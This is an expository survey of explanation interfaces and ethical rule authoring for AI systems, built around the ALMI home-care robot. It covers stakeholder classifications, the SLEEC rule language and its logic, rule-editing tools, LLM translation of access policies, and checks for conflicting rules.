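# Explanation Interfaces for the People Who Set, Inspect and Answer for an AI System's Rules

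## Who sets an AI system's rules and who needs its reasons

An explanation interface is the part of an AI system that shows people why the system acted as it did. If the system follows explicit ethical or legal rules, the interface often also lets people write, check and change those rules. Its users range from software developers to people who have never programmed. They include people who know the law or have studied ethics, people who supervise the system, and people who are affected by it but never chose to deal with it.

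Serving all of them was already difficult before modern machine learning. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs that applied hand-written knowledge in fields such as medicine and geology. They could fairly easily make these programs print their reasoning steps. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, recall that developers often found these traces hard to interpret. End-users understood very little of them, because the steps did not resemble the way a specialist thinks.

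*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), a position paper by philosophers and engineers, states that a machine's reasons for behaving well come from its designers, users and regulators, whereas a person can have her own motives. Several actors with very different levels of technical skill therefore have to define and refine the ethical requirements, and each needs to be convinced that the machine meets them. (An actor here is any person or body with a role towards the system; a rule author is an actor who writes or changes its rules.) So the requirements need a form that works for the machine and for all of these actors. Charisi and colleagues found no settled method for this, but they name three candidates: a set of legal or formal rules, a set of example scenarios that test particular ethical choices, and a statistical envelope around a large number of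 test cases.

They also give two different lists of the people involved. When they ask who must have confirmation that the machine behaves ethically, they list designers and engineers; users, owners and customers; and regulators and insurers. When they ask who needs transparency, they list users; regulators and accident investigators; ethicists and lawyers; and society at large. The second list omits designers and adds ethicists and lawyers. They say the question of who counts is still open, but a team that worked from only one list would leave somebody out.

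### A care robot and an invented incident

ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction) is a prototype robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments who live at home. It combines AI components for perception, speech recognition, reasoning and planning with PAL Robotics' TIAGo, a mobile robot with an arm. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) use ALMI to show how a team can turn broad principles into requirements that engineers can test.

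Potential users and their carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona helped define two jobs for the robot. In one, it helps the user cook a simple pasta dish by bringing the ingredients and reminding her of the steps. In the other, it calls emergency support if it detects her lying on the floor or if there is a fire. A further capability, checking whether the user assents to a call after a fall, came from existing ethical frameworks for AI.

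The Normative Requirements Repository's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)* entry lists four people as the source of the robot's rules: a computer scientist, a specialist in social and moral psychology, a person with a background in moral psychology and law, and an engineer who works on goal modelling. The list includes no users, carers or operators, although users and carers had a say in what the robot would do.

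The University of York's *Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction (ALMI)* page describes the robot as a proof of concept, and its demonstration video shows a simulated fall. The following incident is also invented. At 10:00:00 the user falls. The robot asks whether it should call for help, and she refuses. At 10:01:30 a smoke alarm sounds. At 10:02:00 the robot calls the emergency services.

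Several people now have reason to ask why. The user wants to know what happened to her refusal. A developer wants to know whether the speech recogniser registered it, and a lawyer wants to know whether some duty required the call. The person supervising the robot from the care provider's control room may want to know whether she should have stepped in during the thirty seconds after the alarm.

### Rules, causes and justifications

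How much anyone can find out about a machine's behaviour depends partly on how the machine acquired it. Charisi and colleagues distinguish explicit rules from learned behaviour. With explicit rules, developers choose the rules or an ethical theory in advance and build the decision procedure around them. In one system they describe, a software agent uses its developers' ranking of principles, such as doing no harm and not damaging property, to pick the least unethical action available.

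Learned behaviour comes from examples or rewards. Charisi and colleagues summarise work in which Anderson and Anderson gave a program pairs of actions from ethical dilemmas, with the more ethical action in each pair marked. Whole numbers recorded how far each action involved harm, benefit or respect for autonomy. The program used these cases to extract a general principle for preferring one action to another.

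Developers can verify explicit rules before anyone uses the system, which is a large advantage in a home with a vulnerable person. However, they must spell out all the common sense the rules rely on. Having the system learn its behaviour seems to avoid that work, and perhaps also the need to choose an ethical theory, but Charisi and colleagues doubt the second part. Somebody still decides which features of a situation the program considers, and recording consequences but not motives already largely determines the theory. Learned behaviour is also hard to certify, because nobody can be sure that the system will find an acceptable answer in a new case.

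Most real robots combine explicit rules with learned components. Often a component called a governor checks the system's intended actions against the rules before the system carries them out. If ALMI had a governor, it could respect a refusal only if the speech recogniser had correctly reported one, so a person who inspected only the rules would miss part of what determines the decision. The rules may also leave gaps on purpose. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a humanoid care robot for diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. Nine rules constrain the robot's behaviour, but severe physical problems are left to its default mission logic. If the robot called an ambulance for a patient with such a problem, nobody could explain the call by citing one of those rules.

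The question "why did the robot call?" has two different answers. A causal explanation describes what in the system produced the call: which component issued it, on what input, and after which internal steps. A justification shows why stated rules permit or require the call, whatever produced it. In one hypothetical case, a software fault discarded the user's refusal, and the robot called at 10:02:00 because it was still treating the fall as an ordinary emergency. Because there was also smoke, a duty to call for help in case of fire would still justify the call. But a developer who read only the justification would leave the fault in place, and the robot might ignore a refusal after another fall when there is no fire to justify calling.

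Definitions in the literature often combine causes and reasons. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), for example, defines an explanation as information that outlines "the cause and reason" for an output. A governor does link the two more closely, since its check is one of the causes of what the robot does, and a log of the check shows both the rule and its effect. But the log is only a partial account, because it shows that the governor let the call through without showing why the planning component proposed it.

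Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the system actually did. It is the main test of a causal explanation, but a justification can be sound without describing anything that happened inside the machine. For learned components, a faithful explanation is hard to keep short. Charisi and colleagues point out that a complex system may weigh a million features, and that any account a person can read will name the top few and ignore the rest, so it must be a partly inaccurate simplification or an outright lie. Preece and colleagues are less severe about explanations that come from a simpler model imitating the system's behaviour after the fact. They consider these useful in some cases, but say that whoever offers them to users or ethicists should state clearly that they are approximations. For ALMI, the problem applies mostly to the camera and the speech recogniser, because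 a short list of explicit rules does not need compressing.

An explanation method is the procedure that computes why a system produced an output. A view is the part of an interface that presents the result, built for one actor's task. Charisi and colleagues separate the two when they suggest that assisted-living robots should have a "Why did you do that?" button. The user presses the button and hears a sentence, which an "explanation module" works out. They expect the module to be fairly easy to build for a robot with a fixed set of responses and hard for one that learns its ethics. In both cases, they add, the interface for a non-technical user needs very careful design of its own.

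*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) extends the chain further. A method provides information, a person works through it to understand something, and her understanding affects whether she gets what she wanted. Context influences each step after the information arrives. A user's dissatisfaction is therefore weak evidence against a method, since the problem may be the view or the circumstances in which she read it. The chain also suggests that one method can supply several views. For example, a single decision record (the stored inputs, internal states, rule versions and actions) could give ALMI's developer a timeline in milliseconds and its user one spoken sentence.

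### Ways of classifying the actors

A design team needs to know who the actors are to decide which views to build. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) notes that existing classifications typically sort people by their role in an organisation, their experience with machine learning, or both.

Tomsett and colleagues define six roles that people can have in relation to an AI system. Creators own or build the system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs. Executors make decisions informed by those outputs, and decision-subjects are the people affected by the decisions. Data-subjects are people whose personal data was used to train it. Examiners audit or investigate it. In a bail hearing where a judge consults a risk model, the judge is both operator and executor, the defendant is the decision-subject, and the defendant's lawyers become examiners if the case goes to appeal.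 Tomsett and colleagues leave some cases unsettled. For example, they could not quite agree whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when a system recommends a medical treatment.

The scheme fits ALMI poorly at the same point. The six roles suit a system that advises a person who then decides, but no person decided to place the call at 10:02:00. The robot would have to be its own executor, which Tomsett and colleagues leave open when they remark that machines may come to fill more of the roles. None of the six roles is specific to people who write rules. Experts who contribute subject knowledge count as creators, so the moral psychologist who helped to write ALMI's rules would presumably have the same role as the engineer who tunes its camera. Under their scheme, the user who speaks to the robot is an operator, but from here on "operator" means the person who supervises the robot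 while it runs and can intervene.

Preece and colleagues, the same five researchers, then divided the field again by motive, into four communities: developers, theorists who want to understand AI in general, ethicists and users. The ethicists include lawyers, journalists, economists and politicians. In their account, developers and theorists lean towards verification, which means checking whether the team built the system right, while ethicists and users lean towards validation, which means checking whether it built the right system. In the incident, verification would mean checking whether the robot treated the refusal as the rule specifies, while validation would mean deciding whether a refusal should still count once there is smoke, which log data cannot settle.

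Preece and colleagues define the user community too broadly. In their example of an insurance company, it includes the employee who works with an AI tool, the company's director and its clients. For ALMI, it would include the woman on the floor, the person in the control room and the manager of the care provider. They partly concede the problem in a footnote, where they say that people subject to a decision might belong with the ethicists instead, depending on how much power they feel they have over the system's effects.

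Langer and colleagues separate these people into five classes, which are users, developers, affected parties, deployers (who put a system into service) and regulators. From more than 100 publications, they listed nearly thirty things these classes are supposed to want from explanations, from accuracy to informed consent. Most of the publications only assert that explanations help. For autonomy, the value at stake when ALMI's user refuses a call, they list nine publications, none with an empirical test. Where the literature did not specify which class wanted something, they assigned it by what they call mostly common sense.

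Roles are less clear-cut in interviews. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, studied industry practice and found three roles: model builders, breakers and consumers. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, and came to distrust any fixed grouping. The interviews averaged 23 minutes. All but two participants had experience in more than one role. People in different roles sometimes wanted the same thing explained in the same way; legal and contracting professionals, for instance, seemed to have similar needs. Only about half expressed interest in receiving explanations. Many preferred to try the system on different cases or ask an engineer they trusted.

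Hoffman and colleagues conclude that it is more useful to speak of roles, which people take on and leave, than of groups they belong to. That seems right for professionals, but the study's sample consisted of mid-career and senior people with postgraduate degrees, so its findings may not hold for someone with a mild cognitive impairment who has just fallen.

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to classifying people by role or level of expertise, because both methods infer a person's needs from her category. The label "consumer", for example, covers a doctor and her patient, who need different accounts of the same diagnosis. The researchers instead describe what people know separately from what they want to do. Knowledge can be formal (theory from a long education), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience and values), and each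 kind can concern machine learning, the subject matter of the data, or the setting in which people encounter the system. Needs have three levels. The long-term goals are understanding and trust. Below them are seven objectives, including debugging a model, ensuring compliance, justifying an action and contesting a decision. At the bottom are concrete tasks, such as judging whether a single prediction is reliable.

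The levels do not match one to one. For example, the single task of detecting mistaken or arbitrary behaviour serves a developer debugging the system, an auditor checking compliance and a user contesting the call. Explanation methods appear only below the tasks, as ways of carrying them out. The scheme also accounts for expertise that ALMI's user has and that a scale from novice to expert would miss. She may know nothing about speech recognition, but she knows what she meant when she refused and whether she was hurt or had merely sat down hard.

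### Who may change what, and who asks what

All of these classifications mainly cover people who receive explanations. A robot with editable rules also raises the question of authority, meaning what each person may change and what she may read. The table below shows one workable allocation of these rights for ALMI and does not describe the project's own. It includes the care provider because somebody has to answer for putting a set of rules into service. Of the classifications above, only that of Langer and colleagues gives deployers a separate class. The table's typical questions are narrower versions of those in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2021), where engineers ask how a model was tested and on what data, and ethicists ask whether it is biased and whether the user has a right to challenge it.

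| Actor | May change | May read | Typical question | Decision that depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Code, learned components, sensor settings; may propose rules | Rules, test results, technical logs; personal data only where a fault requires it | Which component issued the call, and on what input? | Repair, retrain or leave alone |
| Ethicist | May propose rules and comment on them | Rules with their reasons, known conflicts, anonymised cases | Whose interest prevails when a refusal meets a danger to life? | Endorse a rule or send it back |
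| Lawyer | May propose rules and object to them on legal grounds | Rules with their legal sources; the record of a disputed case | Did a legal duty require this call, or forbid it? | Advise for or against release; pursue, defend or settle a claim |
| Care provider (deployer) | Releases or withdraws a version of the rules | Rules, results of checks, objections, incident summaries | Has this version passed its checks, and who objected? | Put the version into service or hold it back |
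| Operator | May pause the robot or override an action; no rules | Live state, the next intended action, the rule in force | What is it about to do, and is it right? | Step in or let it continue |
| Auditor | Nothing | All rule versions, test results, a sample of decision records | Does the running robot match the approved rules? | Certify, or demand changes |
| Investigator | Nothing | The full decision record around the incident | What happened between 10:00:00 and 10:02:00, and why? | Findings on cause and responsibility |
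| Affected person | Personal preferences, within limits that the provider has approved | A plain account of actions that concern her; her own data | I refused. Why did you call? | Accept, complain, or change her preferences |

The reading rights are limited partly to protect privacy, since ALMI has a camera in somebody's home and visitors pass in front of it. Tomsett and colleagues expect a system's owners to grant different roles different levels of access, for example by withholding explanations that would reveal another person's data. They also mention intellectual property, which can conflict with the need for explanations. Charisi and colleagues think that lawyers and ethicists need to understand how a robot reaches an ethical decision, and that manufacturers may well treat that process as proprietary. In disputed cases, the table gives the lawyer and the investigator access to it, because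 a claim about the call can't be judged otherwise.

In the last row, the user sets rules in a small way. Charisi and colleagues suggest that the user of a care robot might configure its ethical settings, or at least choose from a few presets, but warn that many people will keep the default. If most do, whoever chose the default has in effect chosen the rule, and the provider should review that default as strictly as any other rule.

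Some people have more than one role. A developer might also cover night shifts as an operator, for example. Giving her the reading rights of both roles does little harm. Giving her both roles' rights to make changes is riskier, because she could then rewrite a rule during the incident it governs, and an investigator would later find it hard to tell an emergency override from a change of policy. A sensible interface has her act in one role at a time and records that role with each action. Tomsett and colleagues allow one person to hold any combination of roles, which is reasonable as a description of what happens, but some combinations should not be allowed. An auditor who helped write the rules, for instance, would be certifying her own work.

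Separating what people know from what they need, as Suresh and colleagues propose, makes it easier to decide what to show a lawyer who can program. She has formal knowledge of the law and instrumental knowledge of software. Her objective is still compliance, so her view still opens with the duty behind each rule and whether the robot met it. Her programming skill is a reason to let her also read the rule's formal text and, in a disputed case, the logged events without a paraphrase, but it does not give her the right to edit the code. Such people may be fairly common. In the interviews by Hoffman and colleagues, 11 of the 18 participants said that they or others in their position sometimes need the technical details.

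The ethicist may propose a rule but not release it, because a new rule can conflict with existing ones. Calinescu and colleagues place two kinds of check between proposal and deployment. One looks for faults in the whole set of rules, such as a pair that the robot cannot always obey together, and the other tests whether the robot complies. An ethically sound rule can fail both, for instance because it depends on something the robot cannot sense. A failed rule goes back to the people who wrote it, since they should choose between conflicting duties rather than leave a developer to do so in code. The ethicist's interface therefore has to show her why her rule failed, in terms of the duties and situations she had in mind. She also has to write the rule in a form that she can read and a checking program can process, so that both work from the same text.

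## Writing ethical rules in a shared rule language

SLEEC is a small rule language that researchers at the University of York built so that lawyers and ethicists could write requirements for a program to check. The name stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, the kinds of norm that people express in it. A requirement that comes from such a norm is called a normative requirement. In SLEEC it becomes a near-English rule that requires the robot to respond in a stated way when something happens, unless an exception applies. A group of people makes most of the important decisions before anyone writes a rule.

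### From a principle to a rule

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a group can turn a principle such as autonomy into a rule that a robot can follow. Its example is a robot that helps people dress at home. Calinescu and colleagues use a version of this process for ALMI.

The group needs a list of what the robot can sense and do, which it gets from the roboticists. The dressing robot has cameras, voice recognition and control of the curtains, and the user wears a smart watch that detects falls. Calinescu and colleagues list these capabilities first, while Townsend and colleagues list them after choosing the principles. The order makes little difference, because Townsend and colleagues choose the principles with the robot's capabilities in mind.

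The principles come from moral philosophy, law, professional codes, and religious and cultural texts. Domain experts, community groups and members of the public can add to them. Townsend and colleagues start with the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven duties, which include fidelity, justice and not harming others, and add principles such as autonomy and privacy. They leave the list unranked because they think the importance of a principle depends on the situation.

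A principle is too abstract for a robot to act on, so the stakeholders look for a proxy, something definite to stand in for it. The dressing robot's stakeholders found six proxies for three principles. Two were for autonomy, namely assent (the robot asks and the user agrees or refuses) and the user's power to give instructions.

In a guided conversation, the stakeholders then ask which proxies each capability could serve or harm. The healthcare professionals in the dressing example linked the robot's voice to psychological health, because a voice can reassure. They also wanted the robot to be able to call support by voice alone, since the user might be undressed. For ALMI, the stakeholders mapped assent to speech recognition, which gave the robot a capability called humanAssents.

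The group then writes a preliminary rule, for example that the robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to. Stakeholders and domain experts look for anything else the rule affects. The user may be undressed, so obeying her could expose her to people in the street. The group adds an exception, checks the new version and finds another problem: a user who is highly distressed may need the curtains open even if she is undressed. The group keeps revising the rule until nobody raises a further concern. When two principles conflict, the group chooses the one that matters more in that situation.

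Townsend and colleagues think consultation makes the resulting rules more legitimate even when disagreements remain, and they don't expect everyone to agree. They call the process a proof of concept. It calls for users to take part throughout, but according to the York repository, ALMI's published rules came from four specialists.

### What the language contains

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) define the language in detail in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*. They developed it with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who strongly preferred its wording to the "if-then-else" of ordinary programming, particularly for rules with several exceptions.

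A SLEEC file has two blocks. The first defines the robot's capabilities and parameters, and the second contains the rules, which use only the names defined in the first. There are three kinds of definition:

- An event is something that happens at an instant, such as a fall, a user's request or a call the robot makes. Event names start with a capital letter.
- A measure is a value the robot can look up whenever it needs it. It can be true or false, a number, or a step on an ordered scale such as light, moderate and strong. Measure names start with a lower-case letter.
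- A constant is a setting, such as a time limit. Its value can stay open until somebody installs the robot, so that it can reflect the home or the user's preferences. Constant names are all in capitals.

A rule then has this general shape, in which the guard, the time limits and everything from "otherwise" onwards are optional:

```
RuleName when Event and guard
         then Response within time otherwise OtherResponse
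         unless condition then DifferentResponse
```

The event and the guard together form the trigger. The guard is a condition on measures, and the rule applies only if the guard is true when the event happens. The response is an event that must occur, "within" sets its deadline, and "otherwise" gives a fallback if the deadline is missed. A response can also be a prohibition, written with "not". A prohibition must have a time limit, since the robot would otherwise lose that action for good. With "not", "within" sets how long the ban lasts, which a newcomer could easily misread.

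The "unless" part, called a defeater, cancels the response or replaces it with another. A rule can have several defeaters. If the conditions of more than one are true, Calinescu and colleagues let the outermost one decide, which in a plain chain is the last one written. Getir Yaman and colleagues give the example of a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm when its camera starts. If a person is nearby, the drone must fly home instead, because a loud alarm would be antisocial. If the air is hotter than 35 °C, the rule requires nothing, because the heat suggests a fire and the drone may film freely.

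Rules written in the language can also require a system to explain itself. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) includes a rule that a system must explain an adaptation of its behaviour within two minutes of making it. The rule does not specify whether the user must be able to understand the explanation.

### Three rules for the care robot

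Calinescu and colleagues give three sample rules for ALMI. The table goes through them clause by clause.

| Rule | Clause | What it commits the robot to |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | when MealTime | Act when a timer signals the user's scheduled meal |
| | then InformUser within 10 minutes | Tell her within ten minutes |
| | unless userOccupied then RemindLater | If she is busy with something personal, put the reminder off |
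| R2 | when SmokeDetectorAlarm | Act when the smoke alarm sounds |
| | then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | Call for help within two minutes, with no exceptions |
| R3 | when HumanOnFloor | Act on detecting a person on the floor |
| | then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | Call for help within four minutes |
| | unless (not humanAssents) | Check whether she agrees to the call |
| | then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | If she does not, make no call for four minutes |

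RemindLater in R1 has no deadline. A robot could put the reminder off indefinitely and still obey R1, and the user could miss her dinner. The group would need a time limit or a further rule to prevent this.

R2 has no defeater, so it applies regardless of what the user wants or what caused the smoke. ALMI helps people cook, and if a pan burns, R2 requires the robot to make an emergency call even if the user is standing beside it saying that everything is fine. The group may well want that, since a false alarm does less harm than a fire, but they should be aware that they have made this choice.

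R3 forbids the robot to call after a refusal, rather than just releasing it from its duty to call. The ban ends after four minutes. After that, R3 neither forbids nor requires a call, so if a woman is still on the floor after five minutes, only another rule can require the robot to call.

In the invented incident, the user falls at 10:00:00 and refuses help, so R3 forbids a call until 10:04:00. The smoke alarm at 10:01:30 triggers R2, which requires a call by 10:03:30. The call at 10:02:00 obeys R2 but breaks R3. A call at any other time before R2's deadline would also have obeyed R2 and broken R3. A checking program can find this conflict before anyone installs the robot.

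### How "unless" becomes logic

A checking program needs an exact meaning for every word in a rule, and the difficult word is "unless". Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate rules of this kind into classical logic. They first argue that the statements on either side of "unless" can both be true. In "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome", she might be in Rome and attend remotely. The sentence suggests that she won't attend from Rome, but a speaker can withdraw that suggestion without contradicting herself, so it isn't part of the meaning. In "Ana is in Florence unless she is in Rome", the word seems to mean that exactly one statement is true, but only because nobody can be in two cities at once.

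They therefore translate "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", which leaves open what happens when B is true. Rules usually close that gap with a second part, "in which case C". The full translation is:

(not B → A) and (B → C)

The first half of R3 requires the robot to call if the user assents, and the second half forbids it to call if she does not. If the rule had ended after "unless (not humanAssents)", the robot could still have called after she refused, and an ethicist could have wrongly believed that the rule protected the user's autonomy.

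When a rule has several exceptions, the translation must put them in order. Troquard and colleagues nest them, so that each exception qualifies only the one before it. The curtain rule then becomes three statements, which all assume that the user has asked for the curtains to be opened. If she is dressed, the system should open them. If she is undressed and not highly distressed, it should keep them closed and tell her why. If she is undressed and highly distressed, it should open them.

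This differs from the precedence that Calinescu and colleagues give, although the curtain rule hides the difference. The drone rule shows it:

| Person nearby | Above 35 °C | Outermost true exception decides (Calinescu and colleagues) | Each exception qualifies the one before (Troquard and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound the alarm | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | No | Fly home | Fly home |
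| Yes | Yes | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| No | Yes | Nothing required | Sound the alarm |

In the last row, the two readings give different duties for the same text. Troquard and colleagues note in a footnote that the exceptions could be grouped the other way, which would give the result in the third column. R1 to R3 have at most one defeater each, so both readings agree on them. Different tools use different translations. Getir Yaman and colleagues translate rules into tock-CSP, a notation for timed processes in which an event called "tock" marks each unit of time. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* builds on a translation into classical logic and adds the time limits, including an "after" for responses that must wait. A team that checks its rules with one tool and enforces them with another should run a case like the drone's last row through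 both.

Troquard and colleagues' logic does not measure time, so a team can use it to derive that the robot ought to call, but not by when. The team can use standard solvers to work out which duties follow from the rules and the sensor readings. Troquard and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every set of rules. Three short rules probably won't slow a solver down, but a large set might.

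### An editor for people who do not program

A rule language that reads almost like English is still a formal language, and small mistakes can stop a rule from working. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes how eight people used an early version of the tool. Two were engineers, and the others came from medicine, law, ethics, philosophy, psychology and safety analysis. Each received a description of a system's capabilities and wrote normative requirements for it as SLEEC rules, for a total of 233 rules.

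They found the writing difficult and slow. They forgot to define events, gave measures the wrong data type or mistyped a name, and the tool did not point out these mistakes. They often had to guess what was wrong, which frustrated them and held up the work.

The new version has an editor designed to address these complaints. It offers rule templates for the author to fill in, and completes keywords and the names of events and measures she has just defined. It also reports syntax errors and misused names and types, and lets her collapse the parts of a long file she isn't working on.

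The editor can immediately flag a mismatched name that a person would miss. For example, Calinescu and colleagues' published rules call the robot's action CallEmergencySupport, while Kolyakov and colleagues use CallEmergencyServices in a similar rule about smoke. A rule copied from one set to the other would refer to an event that doesn't exist there.

It can't flag a rule that is well written but wrong. Calinescu and colleagues give the ban in R3 as four minutes in the rule itself but three minutes in their discussion of it. Both are valid durations, so only someone who knows what the group agreed can say which is right. An editor could help by showing each rule next to the principle, the proxy and the people it came from.

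The editor runs on the IntelliJ Platform, which is made for programming tools and may be unfamiliar to ethicists. Nobody has measured the writing aids separately. Kolyakov and colleagues' later trial focused on the tool's reports of faulty rules, though they credit auto-completion with part of the time participants saved.

### When the rule language is too small

SLEEC fixes what it means for the robot to be obliged to do something, so people writing rules in it can change the rules but not that meaning. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what obligation means and have developed many deontic logics, or logics of obligation, permission and prohibition. These logics differ, for instance, in how they treat a duty that arises only because another has been broken, such as a company's duty to erase data it should never have collected. SLEEC's "otherwise" covers a simple case, a duty that arises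 when the robot misses a deadline.

LogiKEy is a framework for people who need to choose or change the logic itself. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) defines deontic logics inside higher-order logic, a very expressive language in which statements can be about properties and other statements. Each operator's meaning is written in higher-order logic. For example, "possibly P" becomes "there is some situation reachable from this one in which P is true". An existing theorem prover such as Isabelle/HOL can then work with the new logic, without anyone having to build a prover for it.

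The framework has three layers. The bottom layer holds the logics, the middle one holds the ethical or legal theories written in them, and the top one holds the examples and applications. If an example produces an absurd result, the team can change the theory or the underlying logic. Benzmüller and colleagues have applied the framework to data protection law and to a principle by the moral philosopher Alan Gewirth from which he derived basic rights. Both would be hard to express as "when, then, unless" rules.

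One drawback of this freedom is that higher-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no program can settle every question in it, although Benzmüller and colleagues report that this often doesn't get in the way. The larger obstacle is that anyone who works on the bottom layer has to know higher-order logic and the technique for embedding other logics in it. A library of ready-made logics gives beginners something to copy, and bachelor's, master's and doctoral students have completed projects with it. Those projects are good evidence that students can learn the method, but weak evidence that a lawyer with only an afternoon could review ALMI's rules.

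SLEEC seems the better choice for ALMI because the people who must approve the rules can read them. A specialist could still use LogiKEy to examine a disputed principle and explain the result to the group in plain words. Benzmüller and colleagues also intend LogiKEy for justifying a system's actions, where expressive power may matter more.

### Translating plain language into code

An author could write rules in ordinary sentences and have a large language model translate them, rather than learn a rule language. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a tool that does this for access policies, which determine who may read or change what. The tool produces Rego, a language in which organisations write policies for a program that allows or denies each request. ALMI needs such policies too, for instance to let an investigator read the decision record of the incident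 she is investigating.

The tool first checks whether a sentence is a policy and splits it if it contains several. It then extracts six components: the decision (allow or deny), the subject, the action, the resource, the condition and the purpose. It compares these with the organisation's list of valid terms and stops if something essential is missing. Otherwise it writes the code, compiles it and runs tests it has generated. A web page shows the result of every stage and lets the user edit it.

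The tool accepted 389 of 485 sentences as policies and produced code that compiled for 371 of them. Of those, 82.2% passed a test in which the policy should allow a request, and 98.9% passed one in which it should deny it. The second result is weaker evidence that the code is correct, because the code denies any request that no rule allows, so a policy that allowed nothing would also pass.

A more serious weakness of the tests is that the tool derives them from the same six components as the code. Suppose the tool drops the words "she is investigating" from the sentence about the investigator. The code would then let every investigator read every record, but the test would still pass because it checks only whether an investigator can read a record. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy recognise this risk of correlated errors and plan to generate the tests separately.

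Such losses do occur. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, compared a later version of the system with a single request to the same language model. They list errors that compiling can't reveal. Conditions such as "for their team" disappear, "the assigned nurse" becomes any nurse, and a prohibition becomes code that doesn't prohibit anything specific. The staged system turned 7 of 8 prohibitions into working deny rules, compared with 3 of 8 for the single request, though eight cases is a very small sample.

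The staged system produced code that passed every check for 50.3% of the 372 sentences, compared with 15.3% for the single request. Much of that gap arises because the single request produced code for only 77 sentences. On those 77, the pass rates were 90.9% for the staged system and 74.0% for the single request. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy caution that code that passes the checks may not match what the author meant.

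A rule author who can't read code needs another way to check the translation. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy chose Rego partly because they believe non-technical users can validate it, but they report no study in which such users tried. She would do better to check the six components, where a missing condition shows up as an empty field. She can also write down a few cases and the outcomes she expects before she sees the translation, so that the tests don't repeat its mistakes. For a sentence such as "don't call for help if she refuses, unless there is a fire", she would list a refusal without smoke, a refusal with smoke, and a user who doesn't answer. The last case would show her that her sentence is incomplete. A team can also choose to translate her rules into SLEEC, which she can read herself.

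### Vague terms, missing sensors and poor proxies

The curtain rule makes an exception for a user who is "highly distressed". In Troquard and colleagues' translation, this is a single variable that is either true or false. In a real home, the robot has to work out its value, and Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest inferring distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. Somebody, probably a developer, then picks the level that counts as high, and this threshold becomes part of the ethical rule even though the rule's text doesn't include it. If the threshold is too low, the robot may open the curtains on an undressed user who is merely annoyed, and if it is too high, the robot may keep them closed when the user is frightened.

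SLEEC does allow the author to make the limit explicit by defining distress as a numeric measure and comparing it with a named constant, which the ethicist can then question. The ethicist would still need to see or hear some cases close to the limit, because she can't judge from a number alone how distressed a person is. Townsend and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act, a proposal when they wrote, could also require a provider to tell users that a system is recognising their emotions.

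Some norms never become rules because the robot can't detect the situations they concern. Townsend and colleagues insist that nobody can write a rule for a capability that doesn't exist. The group can ask for a new sensor, but that may create a new problem. For example, a camera that detects movement intrudes on privacy far more than an infrared sensor does. Calinescu and colleagues accept that the group should sometimes abandon the robot. The group is probably more likely to drop the norm quietly, and later readers of the rules can't tell that it was ever discussed. Keeping a list of the norms that have no rule, with the reason for each, would prevent this and take little effort.

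A proxy can also misrepresent the value it stands for. R3 forbids a call if the user doesn't assent, but an unconscious person can't assent, so the rule stops the robot from calling when the user most needs help. Calinescu and colleagues fix this with a second measure, userResponsive, which limits the ban to cases where the user can respond and still doesn't agree. The robot then has to check whether the user can respond, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and watching for a reaction. A measure with three values (agrees, refuses, no answer) would have exposed the problem earlier, because the rule's author would have had to decide what the robot should do when the user doesn't answer.

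Even the repaired rule records only whether the user agrees, not why. Townsend and colleagues describe autonomy as an effective capacity to make one's own decisions, and ALMI's users have mild cognitive impairments. The rule sets humanAssents to false whether a woman refuses because she is embarrassed or because she doesn't understand that she has fallen. A microphone can't distinguish these cases, but someone who knows her might. This is a reason to agree with her and her carers, before any fall, how much weight the robot should give to a refusal.

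## Showing rule authors where their rules conflict or leave gaps

ALMI's smoke rule and fall rule each make sense alone, so the conflict between them is easy to miss. R2 can require a call after a smoke alarm while R3 still forbids one because the user has refused help after a fall. A program can find such a conflict from the rules alone. Researchers call such faults well-formedness issues, and *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines five of them.

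### Five kinds of fault

The definitions use traces, which are records of the events at each moment, the time, and the value of every measure. A set of rules allows some traces and excludes others.

- A vacuous conflict makes a rule impossible to obey whenever it applies. Suppose a carer who is tired of false alarms adds a rule that forbids ALMI to call for five minutes after a smoke alarm. R2 requires a call within two minutes, so every smoke alarm now forces the robot to break a rule.
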